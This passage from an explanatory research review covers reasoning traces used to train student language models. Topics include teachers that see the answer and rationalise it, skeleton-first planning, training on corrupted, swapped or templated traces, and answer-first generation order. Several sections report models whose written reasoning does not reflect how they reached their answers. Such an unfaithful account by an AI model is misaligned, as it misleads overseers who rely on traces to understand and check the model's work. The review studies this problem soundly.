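| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer shown, no further instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0% |
| Told to hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7% |
| Told to hide it, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 36.1% |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 54.8% |

The first three columns of figures use a display scale, not percentages. Zero is the average for traces written without the answer, and 50 is the median of the four methods in the table. A trace is in the low-dependence zone if it scores below 50 on both entropy reduction and surprise removed.

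Hiding the answer slightly lowered the overlap in words, as expected, but dependence during writing rose from 47.5 to 52.5. Peng and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep checking that they aren't. A model that must not reveal an answer may likewise have to keep track of it to know which words to avoid.

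They have not tested this idea by looking inside the model, and there is a plainer explanation. Text that refers to a subject only indirectly is harder to predict for a reader who doesn't know the subject than for one who does. The entropy measure would show that difference whether or not the model was monitoring anything.

The effect may also be small. When the team repeated the analysis with Qwen3-8B, the rise was only from 49.6 to 50.8. Peng and colleagues first used a measure of how unevenly entropy varied along a trace. This also suggested that hiding the answer backfired, but most of the effect vanished when they calibrated the measure against traces written without the answer, so they dropped it. It is safer to conclude that a ban fails to reduce dependence than that it reliably increases it. Threats seem to harm the eventual student. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, all six student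 models did worse when the teacher's instructions included a threat than when they had a plain ban.

### Writing a skeleton first

Peng and colleagues' remedy is to have the teacher plan the kinds of steps before it writes the reasoning. The plan is a skeleton of 6 to 12 lines. Each line has one of eight labels (plan, retrieve, infer, evaluate, summarise, backtrack, reflect or branch) and a short description of what to do, without the result: "calculate the ratio", say, and not "calculate 0.5". The teacher then writes the full trace, one paragraph for each line. A shortened skeleton for the man with chest pain might be:

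A templated reasoning trace for sudden chest pain can have five steps: planning by listing the findings that need explaining, retrieving the dangerous causes, inferring by comparing each cause with the findings, evaluating by looking for findings that count against the leading cause, and summarising by stating the diagnosis and how certain it is.

None of these lines points to dissection. They would also suit a heart attack, so a teacher that follows them has something besides the answer to guide its writing.

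All three measures fell, and the share of traces in the low-dependence zone rose from 38.0% to 54.8%. With Qwen3-8B it rose from 37.6% to 50.6%. This means that more of the traces resembled ones written without the answer, but not that 54.8% were genuine reasoning, because the team set the zone's boundary at the middle of its own four methods. A model acting as judge found that 98.9% of the traces still led to the right kind of reply, compared with 99.6% of ordinary reverse traces, so they had not simply become vague.

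The main weakness is that the teacher can see the answer both while planning and while writing. In one check, Peng and colleagues kept the question the same, swapped the visible answer for another, and had the teacher write the trace again. On a measure of how much the content words changed, ordinary reverse traces scored 0.90 and skeleton traces 0.86. With both methods, the visible answer largely determined what the teacher wrote.

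### Do students learn more from skeleton traces?

To see whether lower dependence helps students, Peng and colleagues had a much larger teacher write reverse traces for 100,000 chatbot questions and fine-tuned several models on them. Prompted teachers sometimes left out labels or let results slip into the skeleton, so the team also made a "distilled" version, in which they first fine-tuned the teacher to write in this format. Qwen3-8B scored as follows on AIME 2025:

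| Training | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 70.0 |
| Ordinary reverse traces | 33.3 |
| Teacher told to hide the answer | 35.0 |
| Skeleton first | 40.0 |
| Skeleton first, distilled | 44.2 |

The distilled method recovered about 30% of the performance lost by training on ordinary reverse traces, but the model was still far worse at competition mathematics than it would have been with no extra training.

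Visible answers may not be the only cause of the fall from 70.0 to 33.3. The chatbot questions included no mathematics of comparable difficulty, and a model can lose a skill when it trains on other things. Peng and colleagues did not report an AIME score for a student trained on the same questions with traces written without seeing the answers, which would have separated the two causes. The comparison between trained students is more useful, but on a test of 30 problems the gap between 33.3 and 40.0 is only two problems. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the prompted skeleton made no difference to the AIME score, and the distilled one added 2.5 points.

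The case is stronger for open-ended questions like those in the training data. On ArenaHard, where a model judges the replies, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 when trained on ordinary reverse traces, 56.3 with skeleton traces and 59.5 with the distilled version. In a smaller experiment on the same test, skeleton traces also beat traces that a strong teacher wrote without the answer, even when the teacher kept the best of three attempts (48.2 against 46.7).

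Tang and colleagues got a very different result when they applied the skeleton method to mathematics. They trained students on about 285,000 problems and averaged their scores over six tests. Qwen3-8B averaged 43.3 with correct traces written without the answer, 34.7 with reverse traces from a teacher told to hide the answer, and 12.4 with skeleton traces. The order was the same for the other five students. Tang and colleagues note that the skeleton method was designed for following instructions, not for this kind of problem. Length may be part of the reason. Peng and colleagues request a sentence or two per line in their prompt, and their traces averaged about 356 tokens, whereas the model that Kim and colleagues studied needed about 13,000 to work on hard problems unaided. A student that learns from such brief traces may never learn to search. Tang and colleagues also did not test the distilled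 version.

Their own solution is to rewrite the reverse traces after they are generated. They trained a "translator" model on pairs of traces for the same problem, one written with the answer and one without, then used it to make the remaining reverse traces read more like forward reasoning. This raised Qwen3-8B's average from 34.7 to 36.1. The gain was far larger with a different teacher, Kimi K3, which tended to reveal the answer early. One 4-billion-parameter student trained on its traces went from 7.4 to 26.2.

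In mathematics, giving a teacher model an abstract outline instead of the complete solution can help its student. In *Is More Privileged Information Better?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a student model write its own attempts while a teacher, another copy of the same model, indicated which token should come next. The teacher usually has the complete solution in this kind of training, but they replaced it with an outline of the starting point, the goal, the constraints and the sequence of operations, without the final answer. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.4 on three competition tests with the outline, against 63.6 with the complete solution, and the two smaller models they tried also improved. The gains are modest, but they came from removing information, which fits the idea that giving a teacher too much information can make it a worse model for its student.

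### What a fixed template can give away

Unlike a fixed template, Peng and colleagues' skeletons vary from case to case. Their theory helps to show what difference this makes. Write I(A; R | Q) for the information, in bits, that a trace R carries about the answer A beyond what the question gives. If the teacher writes a skeleton S first, then

I(A; R | Q) ≤ I(A; S | Q) + I(A; R | Q, S).

The first term on the right is what the skeleton reveals about the answer, and the second is what the teacher adds when it fills the skeleton in. A choice among eight labels can carry up to 3 bits, so the labels of a ten-step skeleton could carry up to 30, in principle enough to pick out one answer from a billion. A fixed template carries no information about the answer. For example, if every chest X-ray gets the same twelve headings, the headings cannot indicate what is wrong with the patient.

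But that only makes the first term zero. The teacher still has the answer when it fills in the lines, so all the dependence can move into the second term, for which Peng and colleagues give no limit. The teacher can still mention only the findings that suit the diagnosis and rule out only the alternatives that are easy to rule out.

One experiment by Peng and colleagues used something close to this kind of form. They had the teacher enter each step in set fields, which a program then turned into prose, and compared the results with a looser skeleton in ordinary language. The rigid version had less word overlap (26.5 against 35.6), but it reduced entropy more (36.5 against 31.7) and removed more of the surprise (40.0 against 37.0). More than half of its paragraphs were a single sentence, and Peng and colleagues observed that each field tended to justify one action instead of carrying an argument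 forward. The rigid version still scored well below ordinary reverse traces on entropy reduction and surprise removed, where those traces had scored 47.5 and 52.3.

A structural template can reduce rationalisation in training data, and even a rigid one seems better than none when the teacher knows the answer. Much may depend on how the developer words the steps. A heading such as "Findings that support the diagnosis" instructs the teacher to argue for the answer it has been shown, and a request of that sort caused most of the harm in Lee and colleagues' experiments. A heading such as "What each finding counts for and against" at least calls for a comparison.

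## Do models learn the inference in a trace or only its form?

A student model trained on reasoning traces might learn the inference, so that it writes each step because the question and the earlier steps support it. Or it might learn only the form of reasoning, such as the headings, the length and the habit of writing "wait", and get its answers some other way. It could then easily rationalise, because nothing would make its answers depend on its steps.

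Several teams have tried to separate learning the inference from learning the form by damaging one aspect of the training traces and leaving the rest intact. If a student model improves just as much when its training traces contain nonsense, meaningful content was not necessary for the improvement.

### Corrupted digits and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on 4,618 correct traces that a reasoning model had written for mathematics problems. They then trained fresh copies on damaged traces. Some changes affected the content, such as replacing digits with random ones. Others affected the sequence of steps: the team shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems' traces. These changes to the sequence left the written-up solution at the end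 intact. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests:

| Training traces | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 54.2 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Ending in wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps taken from other problems | 44.5 |

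Corrupting 70% of the digits, which produces statements such as "1+1=3", lowered the average score by 4.3 points. Shuffling all the steps lowered it by 10.2 and left the model little better than before training. Two of the tests are small (one problem on AIME 2024 moves the average by 0.8 points), but that is not enough to explain the larger gaps. Li and colleagues concluded that the structure of a trace matters far more than the content of its steps. The subtitle "Structure, not content, is what matters!" appeared on the preprint but not on the published version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*.

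Structure in this sense is more than a template, though, because each step in a well-ordered trace follows from earlier ones, and shuffling the steps breaks that dependence. A model trained on shuffled steps learned the look of reasoning but gained very little from it. Over 92% of its responses opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

The digit experiment also removes less content than it seems to. If random digits replace 70% of the originals, the right digit still appears in about 37% of positions (the 30% left alone, plus a tenth of the rest), and each wrong digit in only 7%. A student model could therefore average out the noise and still learn to write the right digit. When every digit was random, there was no right digit to learn, and the score collapsed. Li and colleagues apparently randomised the final answers too, so the collapse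 does not show whether the digits in the working mattered.

### Traces that end in the wrong answer

Other teams have found that traces with wrong answers make good training data. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) used Qwen3-4B to generate 48,000 traces, then trained students on either the 22,222 with correct answers or the 25,778 with incorrect answers. The two groups performed nearly equally well in mathematics, science and coding. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter student trained only on traces with wrong answers improved more widely outside mathematics than one trained on traces with correct answers.

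However, a trace with a wrong answer may contain mostly sound reasoning. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read ten Gemma-2-27B-IT traces with right answers and ten with wrong answers. Six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, while four of the right-answer traces were fundamentally flawed. One problem asked how many four-course programmes a student can choose from six subjects if the programme must include English and at least one of algebra and geometry. Gemma gave the right answer, 9, but it counted the three programmes with both algebra and geometry three times and missed the six with only one of them.

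To test the effect of steps that really are bad, the team prompted Gemma to write traces with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with right-answer traces in increasing proportions. They trained a small student model, Gemma-2-2B, on each mixture. The starting loss measures how improbable the traces were under the student model before training, so a lower loss means the traces were closer to the student's own style.

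| Training traces | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Starting loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by people, correct | 17% | 0.86 |
| Gemma, right answers | 23% | 0.57 |
| Gemma, wrong answers | 19% | 0.58 |
| Gemma, 25% entirely flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| Gemma, 50% entirely flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| Gemma, 75% entirely flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| Gemma, all entirely flawed | 8% | 0.59 |

Before any training, the student scored 12% with no examples in its prompt, so training on the entirely flawed traces made it worse. Those traces and the ordinary wrong-answer traces all ended in wrong answers and were about equally close to the student's style, so the 11-point gap in scores between the two sets probably reflects the quality of the steps.

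Content also mattered more on a harder task. In the game Countdown, players combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and one wrong operation makes the attempt fail. The same student scored 36% after training on traces with right answers and 16% after training on traces with wrong answers.

### A hard-coded template

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tested whether a template could stand in for a reasoning model. DeepSeek's R1, which had learned to write long traces through reinforcement learning, answered questions in mathematics, science, logic and coding. GPT-4o, an ordinary model, answered the same kinds of questions with a prompt that prescribed four stages: framing the problem, exploring, verifying and synthesising. The prompt also supplied phrases for moving between stages, such as "Wait" and "What if". Unlike a twelve-step X-ray reading, this template let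 GPT-4o revisit stages any number of times.

After discarding attempts with wrong answers, they had about 18,000 traces of each kind. They also made a version of the templated traces that ended in wrong answers, and one of the R1 data with the traces removed. The students scored as follows on MATH-500:

| Student | Untrained | R1 traces | Templated traces | Templated, wrong answers | Answers only |
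| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.4 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 48.2 | 40.6 |
| Ministral 8B | 52.8 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 62.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 |

Training on the templated traces gave the two smaller students most of the improvement they got from R1's traces. Lippmann and Yang concluded that distilled reasoning relies heavily on surface patterns. But the templated traces, which GPT-4o wrote, also contained real mathematics, since Lippmann and Yang kept only those with right answers. To isolate the effect of the template, they would have had to train other students on GPT-4o traces written without the template. The wrong-answer version kept only about two-fifths to a half of the templated gain, and Lippmann and Yang point out that its working was still correct up to the answer. They don't claim that style alone improves reasoning.

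One result suggests that the students learned little new mathematics. The largest student scored 46.7% on AIME 2024 after training on GPT-4o's templated traces, while GPT-4o scored 16.7% using the same template. The student probably already had the ability, and the training got it to work through problems at length.

### Learning from ten examples

In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only ten worked examples for each of five mathematics tests, and its average score rose from 37.8 to 64.0. Ten examples can't teach a model that much mathematics. The average was still 62.6 with wrong answers in the examples, 52.4 with shuffled steps, 51.6 with garbled characters and 46.7 with mismatched solutions. It fell to 8.3 when the examples contained only answers.

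A model that learns a format for writing out its working still has to do the working, so Yang and colleagues draw too sharp a contrast when they attribute most of the improvement to "format alignment" rather than genuine reasoning. The model that showed this improvement went on to solve 81.2% of the problems in MATH-500. The format did little for models that lacked the ability. On a slightly larger set of tests, ten examples raised Mistral-7B's score from 3.7 to 3.9 and DeepSeek-Math-7B's from 9.9 to 10.2. They made no difference to the much stronger Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which may already have seen plenty of worked solutions.

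### Traces for a different maze

Checking every step of a trace written in ordinary language is difficult. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a correct path and a trace from A*, a standard search algorithm. The trace lists each square that A* adds to its list of places to explore and each square it finishes with, so a program can check whether a model's trace follows the rules of A*. In a "swapped" version of the data, each maze kept its correct path but came with the trace of an unrelated maze.

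The team trained separate models on mazes without loops and on mazes with randomly placed walls. Tested on new mazes of the kind they had trained on, the models found correct paths this often:

| Training data | Mazes without loops | Mazes with random walls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paths only | 10.0% | not reported |
| Correct traces and paths | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Swapped traces, correct paths | 83.3% | 89.1% |

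The swapped models never wrote a valid trace. They wrote what looked like a search of some other maze, then produced the right path for the maze they were given. The result held in another run with a different random starting point, where the scores on mazes with random walls were 64.9% with correct traces and 86.8% with swapped ones. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a similar result in school mathematics, where small models trained on swapped traces solved 82% of problems without writing a valid trace.

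A trace about the wrong maze can't describe how the model found the path, so these traces clearly help without explaining anything. But we can infer little from them about models trained on correct traces. A model can learn to use a correct trace because the path follows from it, whereas a swapped trace contains no information about the path, so training teaches the model to find the path without relying on what the trace describes.

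Another experiment fits this reading. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces in a smaller set of 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell to between 60% and 65%, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. A model can adapt to traces that are always informative or never informative, but it has more trouble when the two kinds are mixed and it can't distinguish them.

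Even models trained on correct traces did not always write valid ones. On mazes with random walls, 81.1% of the correct paths came with a valid trace. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell to 43.4%. On mazes without loops, that share stayed at about 98%.

The advantage of swapped traces also disappeared in a larger model that had already trained on ordinary text. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes without loops. The model solved 99.7% of such mazes after training on paths alone, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped ones. On an unfamiliar type of maze with long corridors, the figures were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%. They regard this as consistent with their main result, because the model did much better with swapped traces than before fine-tuning.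 But training on paths alone worked slightly better than swapped traces on both types of maze, and correct traces worked far better than either on the long corridors. On cave-like mazes, training on paths alone worked best.

### Templated traces in question answering

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tried a similar manipulation with questions in English. One question gives a list of dated facts about a man's jobs and asks who else employed him while he worked at a certain university. A program wrote a trace with the same two steps for every question: identify the type of question, then quote the facts that answer it. These are templated traces, and both steps are easy to check. In the incorrect version, the trace gave the wrong type and quoted the wrong facts, but the right answer still followed. The students' accuracy, in per cent,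 was:

| Questions | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlapping dates | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Overlapping dates | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Overlapping dates | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Web searches | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Web searches | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Simple stories | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
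| Simple stories | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Correct traces clearly beat bare answers in only one of the seven comparisons. Most of these students evidently did not need the two steps to answer, which would explain why wrong steps often did little harm. In the one comparison where correct traces clearly helped, they also did better than incorrect ones.

Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the students learned the structure of the incorrect traces and ignored their meaning. They found no significant link between a correct trace and a correct answer in the two small models trained on incorrect traces. As with the swapped mazes, though, the training itself had broken that link. Training on incorrect traces also didn't reliably make the models produce them. On the questions about dates, Llama-3.2-1B still quoted the right facts 73.6% of the time after training on wrong ones, compared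 with 79.4% after training on right ones.

The team also asked 100 people to rate traces for the questions about dates. Each person saw one of four kinds: R1's own long traces, summaries of them, explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards when given the answer, or the program's correct two-step traces. People rated whether the trace helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion. R1's traces scored 3.31 out of 5, the explanations 4.29, the summaries 4.53 and the two-step traces 4.86.

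The students' results were almost the reverse. According to the companion paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), R1's traces produced the most accurate student in three of four cases, and the two-step traces were among the worst in all four.

These ratings measure plausibility. The participants could not know how any model had reached its answer, and the questions labelled "faithfulness" covered only whether the trace had gaps and whether it fitted the facts provided. They preferred a short, fixed form, and they found reasons written after the answer more helpful than the original working. A developer who judged medical traces by how well doctors liked them could therefore end up choosing rationalisations.

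### Explanations that remain

All these experiments show that students can gain from training on traces with wrong content, but not that a student ignores the content of the traces it writes itself. Researchers damaged the training traces, but the student writes new ones at test time. A model trained on ten garbled solutions may still write correct algebra, and its answers may depend on every line. Li, Lippmann, Yang, Chandra and their colleagues judged their students mainly by final answers and did not systematically check the steps in the students' own traces.

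Some of the gains may come from the extra computation that a longer trace allows, whatever its tokens mean. When Li and colleagues trained their model on short worked solutions instead of long traces, its average score fell to 43.8, below its score before training. On AIME 2024, it wrote about 700 tokens per problem after training on the short solutions and about 16,000 after training on the long traces. But length alone is not enough, since student models trained on shuffled steps, or on steps from other problems, also wrote long traces and did much worse.

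Closeness to the student's style may also help. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase human-written solutions without changing the mathematics. A 9-billion-parameter student scored 37% when trained on the paraphrases, 30% when trained on the originals, and 34% when trained on Gemma's own right-answer traces. Yang and colleagues found that ten examples from R1 worked less well than ten from a much weaker model in the student's own family. Style cannot be the whole explanation, because the entirely flawed traces were just as close to the student's style as the good ones.

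A trace may also be useful mainly as a place to store results. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) did the reverse of most of these experiments by removing the prose from traces and keeping the numbers and symbols. On tasks such as multiplying two five-digit numbers, this made little difference. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), training on only the beginning and end of each trace worked better than training on all of it. A student may therefore need only some of a trace's content, which fits Levy and colleagues' distinction between tokens as stored state and the same tokens read as English.

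A model that answers correctly after a wrong trace may still have used the trace. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often answered correctly even when given corrupted traces. The models, especially the larger ones, could still recover the right answer when the researchers removed the question and left only the corrupted trace. Since these models could not have solved the problem again from the question, they must have used the trace despite its errors.

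## Do fixed steps and their order change the answers?

If following a template's steps helps determine a model's answers, the model should give different answers with the template than without it. Berger and colleagues made this comparison with chest X-rays, though they aimed to build an accurate model, not to test where its answers came from. They developed their twelve-step template with radiologists and other doctors in Bonn and Queensland. After the last step, the model lists what it found, using one or more of 14 labels such as "pneumonia", "fracture" and "no finding".

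### Twelve steps, free prose or labels alone

The team scored the labels with F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses:

F1 = 2 × correct labels ÷ (2 × correct labels + false alarms + misses)

Micro-F1 pools the counts for all 14 labels before computing F1, so common labels dominate. Macro-F1 computes F1 for each label and averages the results, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Suppose a model finds 80 of the 100 images that show medical devices, raises 20 false alarms for devices, and misses all five fractures. Its F1 is 0.80 for devices and 0 for fractures. Across these two labels, its macro-F1 is 0.40 and its micro-F1 is 0.78.

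Berger and colleagues first tried nine prompts on MedGemma-4B, which Google had already trained on medical data. On 500 X-rays, the template ranked third, with 0.498 micro-F1 and 0.245 macro-F1. A free narrative did slightly better, at 0.524 and 0.270, mainly because it missed fewer findings. Two prompts that made the model weigh alternatives did much worse. One had the model compare candidate findings (0.357 and 0.188). The other required a differential diagnosis for every abnormality (0.269 and 0.108), though part of that low score came from the 18% of outputs that the scoring program could not parse.

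The team then fine-tuned MedGemma and a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 2,000 images in each of four formats:

| Training format | MedGemma micro-F1 | MedGemma macro-F1 | Qwen micro-F1 | Qwen macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 0.461 | 0.241 | 0.249 | 0.080 |
| Brief free reasoning | 0.415 | 0.253 | 0.200 | 0.131 |
| Free narrative | 0.376 | 0.180 | 0.264 | 0.075 |
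| Twelve-step template | 0.293 | 0.139 | 0.371 | 0.208 |

The template was the worst format for MedGemma and the best for Qwen. Formatting errors don't explain the reversal, because under 1% of each model's templated outputs were unreadable. Berger and colleagues credit MedGemma's best macro-F1, 0.253, to labels alone in their conclusion but to brief free reasoning in their results.

MedGemma also did far worse after training on templated traces than when the team only prompted it to follow the template. Its micro-F1 fell from 0.498 to 0.293, and the share of true findings it identified fell from 50% to 23%. Qwen did better with the template than with the other formats because it identified 44% of true findings, compared with about 20% with each of the others.

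Berger and colleagues suggest that the twelve steps direct Qwen's attention to structures it would otherwise overlook, whereas MedGemma has already learned to map images to labels, so the steps are redundant for it. That fits the scores, but redundancy alone wouldn't change MedGemma's accuracy. The formats also differed in length and content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the steps.

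Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DRScaffold*, also trained small general-purpose models on a fixed sequence, for questions about crowded rooms and streets. The model lists the relevant objects, then the relations between them, then its reasoning, then the answer. After this training, a model with 3 billion parameters beat a model with 32 billion that answered directly without this training. Here too, the template is only one possible cause, since the smaller model had also been trained on the same kind of question.

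### Did the models memorise the template?

Berger and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is relevant to rationalisation. During training, the models quickly learned to predict the tokens of templated traces accurately, while their token accuracy on free reasoning rose slowly and levelled off lower. They hypothesise that a template's predictable wording inflates token accuracy and encourages a model to memorise patterns, whereas free reasoning forces it to learn how findings relate to labels.

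The training curves are weak evidence for this because any text with fixed headings is easy to predict, whatever else the model learns from it. Training on labels alone also reached high token accuracy quickly. MedGemma got its best micro-F1 from label-only training, while Qwen got its best scores on both measures from the template.

The team did not test faithfulness, for instance by altering a step to see whether the predicted labels changed. Since Gemini had been given the correct labels, its free-form traces could teach a model to rationalise as easily as the templated ones could.

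The finished model, ChexReason, does not use the template. The team started its reinforcement learning from the version of MedGemma trained on brief free reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised macro-F1 from 0.282 to 0.346 on X-rays from Stanford, whose labels follow the same scheme as the training data. It lowered macro-F1 from 0.299 to 0.243 on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, which were labeled by a different method. MedGemma had scored 0.362 and 0.243 on these sets before either stage of training, so together the two stages improved neither score.

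Su, Li and colleagues (2026) compared free and stepwise traces more directly in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*. They fine-tuned two language models to predict from a person's medical history whether dementia would appear in the records within five years. The models learned to write either the label alone or the label after a rationale, which was either free or in numbered steps. As in the X-ray study, the teacher had the correct label when it wrote the rationales.

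Su and colleagues measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who later develops the disease than to one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over many training and sampling settings, labels alone scored 0.734, free rationales 0.604 and stepwise rationales 0.592. Writing a rationale before the answer lowered the score much more than numbering its steps did.

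### When the answer comes first

Most language models write from left to right, and each token can depend only on what comes before it. If a model gives reasons R and then an answer A to a question Q, the probability of the whole output is

P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R).

If it gives the answer first, the probability is

P(A | Q) × P(R | Q, A).

When the answer comes first, the reasons play no part in choosing it. A model that opens with "heart attack" can still mention that the patient's blood pressure differs between his arms, but only after it has given its diagnosis.

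*Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) reports that Claude correctly answered whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9 when asked in the ordinary way, but got it wrong when told to answer first and explain afterwards. In a small trial with GPT-3.5, answering first and reasoning first produced contradictory answers to 7 of 30 questions.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes what seems to be the same failure with a fixed four-step template of situation, task, action and result. The test question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In Jo's earlier study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never got this right without help and got it right 85% of the time with the template. In a follow-up run with the template, the newer Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials.

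Jo then put the same four steps inside an interview-coaching app's 60-line prompt, which also told the model to "lead with specifics". Sonnet 4.6 was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then worked through the four steps, correctly noting that the car had to be at the car wash. With the second profile, seven replies noted this requirement, but only two of the seven recommended driving. Jo blames the instructions that led the model to state its conclusion first. But the long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways, and the experiment used only one question.

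Telling a model to justify its answer can improve the answer even when the justification comes second. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models to state the answer immediately and then justify it. Compared with asking for the answer alone, this instruction improved accuracy in about 85% of the 117 combinations of 13 models and nine benchmarks. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, went from 19.8% to 28.7% on a school mathematics contest. The justification itself cannot have caused the improvement, since the answer would be the same if the model stopped before writing it.

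Sin and colleagues think that a model prepares for its justification while it computes the answer. Asking it to add a summary or a confidence rating instead of a justification helped less, by one to three percentage points on average. They mainly compared answering and then justifying with answering directly, so their results don't show that justifying afterwards can replace reasoning beforehand.

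### Models that don't write from left to right

A language model need not generate its reasoning and answer in the order they appear on the page. A diffusion language model starts with every position blank, predicts all of them at once, keeps its most confident predictions, and repeats. It can therefore fill in the reasoning before the answer, even when the answer is at the top.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, tested this on 1,000 arithmetic problems. Each one hid three or four numbers in about 1,000 tokens of filler and asked for the result of a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. They compared Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right, with a diffusion model, LLaDA-8B:

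| Model | Reasons first | Answer first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% |
| LLaDA-8B, in any order | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| LLaDA-8B, made to write from left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |

Qwen did much better than LLaDA when it could reason before answering, but much worse when it couldn't. LLaDA filled in harder answers later. Out of 256 steps, it filled in the answer to X + Y + Z by about step 10 on average, but didn't fill in the answer to (X − Y × Z) × W until step 203. When Yu and colleagues forced it to write from left to right, it filled in every kind of answer by about step 13.

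Delay explains only part of LLaDA's advantage, because even its left-to-right version beat Qwen when the answer had to come first. Delay also didn't guarantee a correct answer, since LLaDA got only 1 of the 109 hardest problems right. Another diffusion model, Dream, fell between LLaDA and Qwen. Its developers built it from a left-to-right model, and Yu and colleagues suspect that it kept some of that model's behavior.

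### Is agreement between the two orders a sign of faithfulness?

Changing the order might help test whether an explanation is faithful. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) try this with questions about images in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*. They argue that if an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning, the model should give much the same answer whether it writes the explanation or the answer first.

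In one task, a model had to decide whether an image supported a statement, contradicted it or did neither. On the contradictions, a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned scored 79.2 when it gave its reasons first and 52.1 when it gave its answer first, and the two answers agreed 58.1% of the time. After Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same rationales in both orders, the scores rose to 87.4 and 88.4, and agreement rose to 93.5%.

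They take the increase as better alignment between explanations and answers, but it could equally mean that the explanations have less effect on the answers. A model that doesn't use its explanation will give the same answer whether the explanation comes before or after it. If explanations do affect the answer, putting them first should make a difference, as it did for Qwen in Yu and colleagues' arithmetic tasks. The study includes a clear case of agreement without reasoning. When another model, LLaVA, had to match a caption to one of two images, it nearly always chose the first. When the second image was correct, its answers agreed across the two orders 98.7% of the time but were right 0.8% of the time.

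Fine-tuning didn't always make the reasons fit the answers either. When asked what some orange vehicles at an airport were for, the fine-tuned LLaVA correctly answered "air traffic", but its explanation was that they carried passengers.

### Training with the reasons after the answer

Developers can also choose the order in the training data. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, did this with three students that are tiny by current standards, each with about 2 billion parameters or fewer. A larger teacher, which had seen the correct answers, wrote the rationales. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the students' accuracy, in per cent, was:

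| Training text | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 63.1 | 67.8 | 68.5 |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.6 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.6 | 72.2 | 71.1 |

Putting the rationale after the answer worked best for every student and on two other tests. A rationale placed there helped almost as much even with its words in random order. A few well-chosen words linking the question to the answer worked as well as the whole rationale.

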